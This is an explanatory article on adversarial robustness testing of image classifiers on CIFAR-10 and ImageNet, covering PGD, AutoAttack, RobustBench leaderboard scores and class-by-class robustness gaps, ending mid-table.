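# CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as tests of adversarial robustness, and the role of similar classes

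## How adversarial testing works and what CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines it as an altered copy of a clean image that the model labels correctly, where the copy looks the same to a person but receives a wrong label. Models mislabel adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise changes the image much more.

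Researchers mostly test classifiers against such changes on two public collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In both, some classes are more alike than others. CIFAR-10 includes cats and dogs as well as ships and trucks, and ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog. Under the usual scoring, an attack that changes the predicted label from one terrier breed to another counts as a success, just like one that changes it from a terrier to a truck.

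### Budgets and kinds of attack

Adversarial tests limit how much an attack may change an image. A digital image is a list of values, one for each colour channel of each pixel, ranging from 0 to 255 or, after rescaling, from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attack change every value at once by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attack can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

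The same ε therefore allows changes of very different sizes under the two norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A budget can also be too large for the test to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

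An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. In either case, the attacker may have full access to the model, or may have to compute the attack on one model and try it on another, which is called a transfer attack. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways a transfer can succeed in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until model A labels it "dog". If model B also labels it "dog", the targeted attack has transferred, but if B labels it "fox", the attack has transferred only in the untargeted sense. Targeted transfer is far rarer on ImageNet, and many studies report only untargeted transfer, without examining which wrong labels the models gave.

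### Projected gradient descent

Attacks on a known model usually follow its gradient. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number for how badly a model with parameters θ does on an image x whose true label is y. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, uses this once and moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps:

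xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each value separately. The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as descending on the negative loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, started from a random point inside it and took steps of 2.

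The formula for untargeted PGD contains only the true label, y. The attack lowers that label's probability, and the model determines which wrong label replaces it. For a targeted attack, Kurakin and colleagues replace y with the desired label and reverse the sign, so that each step makes that label more probable. They targeted the label to which the model gave the lowest probability, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet tended to produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They saw no such problem with CIFAR-10, whose classes they considered highly distinct.

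### Adversarial training, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the model's loss on a given image. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the parameters on the attacked versions as if they were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. Neural networks do not meet its conditions, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily.

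Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The defence used in the 2017 CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues lowered clean accuracy to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same wide network after ordinary training. The defended model's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Transfer attacks did much less harm. Its accuracy was 64.2% under seven-step PGD computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when the attack was computed on a copy with ordinary training. The best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, have long since passed these figures.

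Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack. If PGD fails on an image, some other change within the budget might still work, so the figure is an upper bound on the share of images that are safe from every change within the budget. Mądry and colleagues thought the bound would be fairly tight. They restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around single images, found that the final losses clustered closely, and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. For some later models, the bound was looser than they expected. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, lowered the measured robust accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model from 60.7% to 50.4% by changing only how PGD scales the class scores before computing the gradient.

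### CIFAR-10 and its relatives

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes. Six classes are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). The training set has 50,000 images, and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 from each class. The makers took some care to keep the labels distinct. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

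CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of Tiny Images, a collection of some 80 million small pictures from the web. Krizhevsky made the subset with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009), he was trying to train a generative model on the full collection. Tiny Images is no longer available. According to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page, it was retracted because such web images may contain sensitive material.

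Four other datasets appear often in the same literature. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. SVHN also has the ten digits as its classes, but its images are cropped from photographs of house numbers. STL-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10, except that monkey replaces frog. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of 600 images each, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The "trees" superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

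### ImageNet and its dogs

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns into synsets, sets of synonyms that each stand for one concept. WordNet arranges the synsets in a hierarchy from general to specific, with whippets under dogs and dogs under mammals. Because each class stands for a concept rather than a word, ImageNet has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, 2024).

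The full collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets by August 2014. In papers on robustness, "ImageNet" nearly always means a much smaller part of it, the 1,000 classes of an annual competition that began in 2010. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers chose the first year's classes by drawing synsets at random and removing the obscure ones by hand. In every year, no class could be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so "dog" and "whippet" could not both be classes. The list can still contain many close relatives, such as two breeds of terrier, as long as neither is an ancestor of the other.

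In 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet competition replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, to test fine distinctions as well as coarse ones. PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, had a single class called "dog". The ImageNet list has not changed since 2012, so everyone who tests robustness on it uses classes chosen for a different purpose, which was to test how well a program can tell similar things apart.

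The result is uneven in other ways too. Ozbulak and colleagues count 410 classes of organisms, among them 130 canines (including wolves and foxes), 59 birds and 13 felines. Only three classes come from the "person" branch, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021): groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

ImageNet's makers collected pictures by entering the names of each synset into several search engines. They added words from the parent synset where these helped ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then reviewed the candidates one class at a time and picked those that contained the object. Harder classes needed more votes, so confirming a Burmese cat might take five workers and confirming a cat far fewer. The competition set contained 1,281,167 training images, 50,000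 validation images and 100,000 test images.

The workers who annotated ImageNet never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) think it unreasonable to expect non-experts to tell apart the dataset's 24 terrier breeds. This difficulty is one source of the flaws in its labels.

### Why an attack tends to reach a similar class first

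Take a linear classifier, one in which the score z of each class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. An image of class y receives the label j once z_j overtakes z_y, so the attacker has to close the gap z_y − z_j. If each pixel value may move by at most ε, the best the attacker can do is move every one of them by exactly ε in whichever direction shrinks the gap. The gap then shrinks by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient, which is the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The smallest ℓ∞ change that turns y into j is therefore

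(z_y − z_j) / ‖∇(z_y − z_j)‖₁

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack based on this formula and its ℓ2 counterpart, which divides by the ℓ2 norm of the gradient. The attack computes the input's distance to every other class and moves the input toward the nearest one.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a picture of a cat the scores cat 4, dog 3 and truck −2. The gradient norm is 50 for cat against dog and 100 for cat against truck. In the second pair of rows in the table, the scores are the same but the gradients are ten times larger, as in a model without any defence.

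| Model | Wrong class | Score gap | Gradient norm | Change needed | Within a budget of 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | Dog | 1 | 50 | 0.02 (about 5/255) | Yes |
| Defended | Truck | 6 | 100 | 0.06 (about 15/255) | No |
| Undefended | Dog | 1 | 500 | 0.002 (about 0.5/255) | Yes |
| Undefended | Truck | 6 | 1,000 | 0.006 (about 1.5/255) | Yes |

An attacker can change the defended model's label for this cat image to "dog" but not to "truck". If the labels included neither dog nor any other class that similar to cat, the model's prediction for this image would count as robust.

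In the undefended model, an attack can reach both "dog" and "truck" within the budget of 8/255, so distance alone no longer determines which class it ends at. An attack that stops at the first boundary, as DeepFool does, would still end at "dog". Untargeted PGD keeps trying to increase the loss until its steps run out. Its first steps head mostly toward "dog", because the model initially gives "dog" about 150 times the probability of "truck". But the whole budget could raise the truck's score about 25 points above the cat's, and the dog's only about 15 points above it, so the highest loss within the budget is in the region classified as "truck". Which class PGD ends at therefore depends on the path it takes.

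Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2015 that their attack could fool undefended networks by changing an image, on average, by 2% to 3% of its ℓ2 length for two CIFAR-10 networks and 0.2% to 0.3% for two ImageNet networks.

The weakness in this argument is that similarity can shrink both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. A picture of a cat plausibly contains much that also raises the score for "dog", which makes the gap small. But two classes that draw on the same features also have similar weights, so the gradient of the difference between their scores is small too, and a smaller denominator puts the boundary further away. In the example, the truck would be the nearer class if its gradient norm were above 300. Whether similar classes are usually the nearest therefore has to be measured.

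The argument is also only first-order, because the formula is exact for a linear classifier, but in a neural network the gradients change as the image does. DeepFool therefore treats the network as linear around the current image, takes a step and repeats the calculation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that this method is greedy and may miss the smallest possible change, though the changes it finds are very small in practice.

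### Similar in meaning and similar in appearance

Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning, which researchers often measure by position in a hierarchy such as WordNet. Visual similarity is closeness in appearance. The two often go together, as with cats and dogs, but not always. Dolphins and sharks look alike, but CIFAR-100 puts dolphins in the superclass "aquatic mammals" and sharks in "fish". It groups streetcars with rockets and lawn-mowers rather than with buses and trains. It also groups mushrooms with fruit and vegetables, though Krizhevsky notes on the dataset's page that they are not really either.

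Attacks change pixels, so we would expect visual similarity between classes to matter more than similarity in meaning, and some evidence supports this. Tian and colleagues found that attacks on SVHN often turn 6s into 8s and 8s into 6s. These digits have similar shapes, but a hierarchy of concepts would not pair them. The same group then gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, with some digits sharing a colour, and adversarially trained a model on them. Under attack, the model confused digits that shared a background, such as 2 and 3. The backgrounds mattered much less on unattacked images. Shared backgrounds may therefore explain part of the apparent similarity between classes in photographs. Most studies still use the concept hierarchy because it is readily available, and Ozbulak and colleagues leave open how to measure the similarity of two classes.

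### Reading a robust confusion matrix

A robust confusion matrix is a table of how often attacked images of each class receive each label. Each row is a true class, and each column is a label the model gave. The diagonal cells count the attacked images that the model still classified correctly, so dividing each by its row total gives the class-wise robustness, which is the robust accuracy for that class. The other cells count the misclassified images by the wrong label they received.

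Tian and colleagues report one full row, for the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They attacked an adversarially trained model with their strengthened PGD, using 20 steps and a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. They also report the labels the model gave the same images before the attack.

| Label given | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
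| Unattacked cats | 18 | 4 | 43 | 710 | 38 | 88 | 64 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
| Attacked cats | 34 | 16 | 82 | 262 | 113 | 254 | 139 | 53 | 14 | 33 |

Clean accuracy for cats is 71.0% and robust accuracy is 26.2%. Of the 738 cats misclassified under attack, 254 were labelled as dogs. That is about a third, compared with the ninth expected if the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Another 387 were labelled as other animals and only 97 as vehicles. The share labelled as animals was much the same before the attack, at 248 of 290 mistakes. For cats, at least, the attack mostly increased confusions that the model already had. These results don't fit well with the view of Kurakin and colleagues that CIFAR-10's classes are all highly distinct.

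Tian and colleagues observed that whole matrices were roughly symmetric about the diagonal in all six datasets they tested, including ImageNet. If many cats were misclassified as dogs, many dogs were also misclassified as cats. In STL-10, almost no dogs were misclassified as trucks.

A class may still be reachable when such a cell has a low count. An untargeted attack happened to leave 33 cats under "truck", but counting how many an attacker could push there on purpose requires a targeted attack.

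## RobustBench: one robustness score per model on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that gives each defended image classifier one score, its robust accuracy under a standard attack and a standard limit on perturbation size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built it because the field had produced more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but it was often unclear which defences made models more robust and which only made the usual attacks fail.

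### From MNIST to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Before RobustBench, researchers usually tested new attacks on two public models for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues considered this too few and suspected that some attacks had become fitted to those models.

MNIST was also a poor guide to other datasets. Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that results on one dataset need not hold on another, and Croce and Hein's later measurements in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) fit that finding. They compared Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, with an improved version of PGD. Against the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack was stronger, leaving a robust accuracy of 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for the improved PGD. Against the same group's CIFAR-10 model, Square Attack was much weaker, leaving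 53.10%, compared with 44.28%. Someone who chose between the two attacks by their MNIST results would have overestimated the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy by nearly nine points.

MNIST had little room for progress either. The best MNIST model in that comparison classified 93.96% of test images correctly under attack, while the best CIFAR-10 model classified 59.53% correctly. RobustBench has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but none for MNIST.

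### Why earlier scores were too high

Nobody can compute the exact robust accuracy of a large network, so RobustBench estimates it by attacking the network, and a weak attack makes the estimate too high.

Croce and Hein retested 49 published models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One defence, adversarial interpolation training, fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. The much older CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored higher, at 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had measured with 20 steps of PGD. An early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, with entries up to late 2020, includes four defences with clean accuracies of 89% to 94% and robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.

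Croce and Hein blame two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. Write z for a model's scores and p for the probabilities it derives from them. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is then

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i  (sum over all wrong classes i)

If the model gives the true label a probability very close to 1, then 1 − p_y and every p_i are close to 0. The computer rounds the whole gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Large scores alone can cause this. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the model's predicted labels but pushes the top probability to almost exactly 1.

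This happened with a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues that had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the gradient made PGD far more effective. Tian and colleagues used a similar rescaling to strengthen PGD.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

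AutoAttack suits a leaderboard because nobody has to tune it for each new defence. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

**APGD-CE** is untargeted PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It runs for 100 iterations, starting with steps of twice the budget. At set points, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. This lets the attack explore the whole permitted region before refining the result with smaller steps.

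**APGD-T** uses the same search but aims at chosen wrong classes and replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio. For a target class t it is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat the scores cat 4, dog 3, deer 1 and truck −2, with everything else lower. With "dog" as the target, the loss is −1/4.5, or about −0.22. It is still −0.22 if every score is ten times larger, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient.

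**FAB-T** looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model predict a chosen class instead of the true one, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary between classes as flat near the current image. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at each step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

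**Square Attack**, the random search from the MNIST comparison, uses only the model's scores and can query the model up to 5,000 times per image. It doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has made them useless.

Each of these attacks fails badly on some models, though APGD-T fails much less badly than the others. Across the models Croce and Hein tested, APGD-T was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four, whereas APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind.

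### Nine target classes

Croce and Hein limited APGD-T and FAB-T to nine target classes, the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unattacked image. They chose targeted attacks because these were stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, APGD aimed at nine classes gave a lower robust accuracy than its untargeted version for 35 of 36 models, in one case by more than 12 points. This is likely because separate runs toward different classes are less prone to getting stuck than repeated runs that all push toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest.

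The targeted attacks try up to nine wrong classes per image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. If they fail to make the model classify a cat as "dog" or "deer", they still try "ship" and "truck". On ImageNet, nine classes are less than 1% of the 999 wrong ones. For a photograph of a terrier, most of those nine are probably other breeds of dog.

This shortcut is reasonable for the leaderboard, because any wrong label counts as a success and a class that already scores almost as high as the true one is usually an easy target. But the distance to a class depends on the gradient as well as the gap in scores, so the class ranked fifteenth may be closer than the one ranked third. On ImageNet, only the two untargeted attacks could then find it, and the reported score might be slightly too high. Croce and Hein tested one ImageNet model at 4/255. APGD-T left 27.7% of 1,000 images correct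 and all four attacks together left 27.6%, a difference of one image, which suggests that the error is small. This is weak evidence, though, because the untargeted attacks are also more likely to miss.

The choice of targets matters more for anyone who wants to know about serious mistakes. Once AutoAttack has changed the model's prediction from one terrier breed to another, it counts the image as broken and stops attacking it. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a perturbation within the same limit could have made the model predict "truck".

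### The standard budgets and the rules for entry

Croce and colleagues fixed the budgets at values already common in the literature. The budgets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm, and for ImageNet 4/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. They chose budgets small enough that an image's true label should stay the same.

The leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimization problem every time they classify an image. Such designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and testing them properly requires an attack built for each one. Croce and Hein had found that one randomized classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 52.8% scored only 26.3% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness. Croce and colleagues admit that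 the exclusions could bias the leaderboard against good ideas that happen to break the rules, but they accepted this to keep the scores reliable.

AutoAttack can still miss weaknesses, so the leaderboard has a second column, "best known robust accuracy", which gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. The leaderboard ranks models by this number. The maintainers invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

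### Scores as of 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the leaderboard's results for 186 models in four tracks.

| Track | Budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

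These values come from the paper's tables. Some of its figure captions give different values. One gives the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 64%, which is impossible if the mean is 87.49%. The means cover both old and new models, so they are well below the best results. For comparison, a network with ordinary training has a robust accuracy of 0.00% on both datasets.

In all four tracks, the most robust model in *VanillaBench* uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operator to a trained model to suppress small variations in its internal features. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, this model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, measured with the standard attack, AutoAttack. According to the RobustBench leaderboard, an attack adapted to the new operator lowered the robust accuracy to 73.10%. That is below the 73.71% of the same model without the operator, so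 the apparent 1.57-point gain probably resulted from a failure of AutoAttack.

In the model tables that accompany the RobustBench software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues also list lower figures for MeanSparse in all the other tracks, and a different model leads each one.

| Track | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
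| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 75.28% | 73.10% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 44.78% | 42.25% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.12% | 58.92% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm has slowed. The best score rose from 44.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues to 65.87% in October 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. Much of the gain came from more training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the current leader on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 in the training set. They predict a ceiling near 90%. RobustBench's "extra data" column leaves out synthetic images, so it understates how differently the models were trained.

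The leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026, and Bunzel dates its newest model to 2024. A better model may therefore exist that nobody has submitted. The RobustBench software has been updated more recently. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks software packages, recorded a release in April 2025.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not what an undefended model would achieve. To measure how much clean accuracy is lost, Bunzel subtracted a standard model's clean accuracy from that of each robust model. The result depends heavily on which standard model is used. The table gives the mean difference in percentage points.

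| Track | Against the best standard model | Against the same or a similar architecture | Against the same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The comparison with the best standard model mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with the effects of other differences, such as a better architecture. Matching architectures removes some of these effects, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact network. For example, Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. All the approximate matches are on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet figure is the most reliable of the four.

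The CIFAR-100 figure of −17.47 is probably wrong. Bunzel places the MeanSparse model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its approximate match, which implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%. *VanillaBench* gives that accuracy for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. It would be very surprising for such a network to reach it on CIFAR-100, where the best standard model of any kind reaches 96.08%. The baseline seems to come from CIFAR-10 by mistake. The −13.96 from exact matches is a safer estimate, although it is based on only ten models.

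Even with these corrections, robust models lose some clean accuracy. This loss has shrunk on ImageNet, where robust models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.56%, compared with 77.35% for those published in 2024.

### Why the two datasets' scores are not comparable

The leading CIFAR-10 model scores 73.71% and the leading ImageNet model 59.68%. This 14-point difference does not show that the CIFAR-10 model is more robust or that ImageNet is harder by that amount.

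Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which sets an upper limit on robust accuracy because an image that the model mislabels without an attack still counts as an error. The CIFAR-10 leader has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and the ImageNet leader 78.62%, but they keep similar shares of their correct answers under attack, 79% and 76% respectively.

However, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models face different attacks. On ImageNet, the attacker may change each pixel value by only half as much as on CIFAR-10. But an ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the attacker may change all of them. The largest permitted change therefore has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 on ImageNet and 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so neither limit is simply stricter than the other. The ImageNet length also varies between models, because they do not all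 use the same resolution.

The datasets also differ in their labels: CIFAR-10 gives an attacker nine wrong classes to aim for, while ImageNet gives 999, many of them similar to the correct one. CIFAR-100 gives some idea of how much this matters, because its images are the same size as those of CIFAR-10 and the attack budget is the same. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues trained the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, on both CIFAR datasets. In the tables of Croce and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy falls from 93.25% to 70.69% under attack, so it keeps 76% of its correct answers. The CIFAR-100 model's accuracy falls from 75.22% to 42.66%, so it keeps 57%. More classes, more similar classes and having only a tenth as many training images per class are all plausible causes of the larger drop, and this comparison cannot separate them.

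### What one average hides

Two CIFAR-10 models can both score 60% on the leaderboard even if one has a robust accuracy of 60% on every class and the other has 90% on the four vehicle classes and 40% on the six animal classes. The second model would be far worse for a system that has to recognise animals. Results from Tian and colleagues suggest that real models also show large differences between classes. One model averaged about 50% robust accuracy but had only 26.2% on cat images.

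The score also counts all wrong labels equally, so a model that confuses cats with dogs can get the same score as one that confuses cats with trucks.

On CIFAR-10, anyone with the model can recover these details, because the test set has 1,000 images of each class. The instructions from Croce and colleagues for reproducing an ImageNet score use only 5,000 images, an average of five per class, which is too few to measure the robustness of a single dog breed. The sample is barely large enough to rank the best models, because the leader's margin of 0.12 points over the runner-up amounts to six images.

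## Cats, dogs and cars: robustness class by class on CIFAR-10

In 2020 and 2021, three groups broke down the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 models by class. All three found large gaps between classes, with the lowest accuracy on cats. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of cat images cannot be the reason.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a PreAct-ResNet18 and a wider network, WRN28, and attacked both with 20-step PGD at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Tian and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for their confusion matrices and a WideResNet-32-10 to compare attacks, with 20-step PGD at an almost identical budget of 0.031. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, mainly wanted to know whether the gaps between classes depend on the network. They first examined a ResNet18, then wrote out a protocol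 and varied the architecture, dataset and training settings.

### Cats and cars before and after adversarial training

Xu and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet18 twice, once normally and once with adversarial training. The table shows the error rates (100% minus accuracy) for the two classes with the highest clean error after normal training and the two with the lowest.

| | Cat | Dog | Automobile | Ship |
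|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Clean error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Robust error, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust error, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly lower errors for cats after adversarial training (32.8% clean and 82.4% robust), but the abstract's rounded accuracies of 65% clean and 17% robust match the tables.

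Adversarial training worked well for automobiles, where the network lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 65.7 points of robust accuracy. For cats, it lost more clean accuracy (23.5 points) than it gained in robust accuracy (17.3 points).

Deer (74.7%) and birds (68.4%) had higher robust error than dogs. Frogs (51.5%) and horses (47.0%) did only slightly worse than airplanes (44.9%), the weakest vehicle class. The weak group is therefore cats, deer, birds and dogs, four of the six animal classes.

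The pattern also appeared with training against ℓ2 attacks and with WRN28, where the robust error was 77.2% for cats and 29.3% for automobiles. Xu and colleagues found it again with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and can prove that no change below a certain ℓ2 size alters the answer. Because such a proof does not depend on how well an attack works, the gap cannot come only from PGD working better on cats.

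### Whether some classes are simply harder

Cats are hard to classify even without an attacker. Xu and colleagues report that, after ordinary training, the clean error for cats is six times that for automobiles, yet they call the differences between classes "negligible". Benz and colleagues more accurately say that the gap already exists in ordinary models and that adversarial training widens it.

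After ordinary training, accuracy on clean images is 9.5 points lower for cats than for automobiles. After adversarial training, the gap is 28.7 points on clean images and 48.4 points under attack, so more than half of the final gap is present before the attack. Benz and colleagues got a similar result with a ResNet56. Its worst class was about 9 points below the average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training, and under attack the deficit was only somewhat larger.

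Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder, and they prove a version of this for a two-class toy problem. Their CIFAR-10 results support the conclusion in percentage points but not in relative terms, since the clean error roughly tripled for both cats (3.1 times) and automobiles (3.4 times). Percentage points seem the better measure for anyone relying on the classifier, because they show how many more mistakes it makes. But the ratios suggest a less dramatic explanation, in which adversarial training multiplies every class's errors by a similar factor, so the classes that started with more errors gain more.

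A class's error on clean images roughly predicts whether it will be weak under attack, but it is a poor guide to how much error the attack will add. Of the cat images that the defended PreAct-ResNet18 classified correctly, only 27% were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 70% for automobiles. The ranking of classes can also change. Dogs had a higher clean error than deer (26.9% against 20.8%) but a lower robust error. With WRN28, dogs had a slightly higher clean error than cats (26.2% against 24.6%) but a much lower robust error (61.6% against 77.2%).

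Tian and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst class on six datasets. They compared the clean accuracy of ordinary models with the robust accuracy of defended ones, so their figures combine the effects of the training and the attack.

| Dataset | Gap, ordinary model, clean images | Gap, defended model, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 points | 6.0 points |
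| SVHN | 5.5 points | 37.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 points | 52.8 points |
| STL-10 | 36.1 points | 51.0 points |
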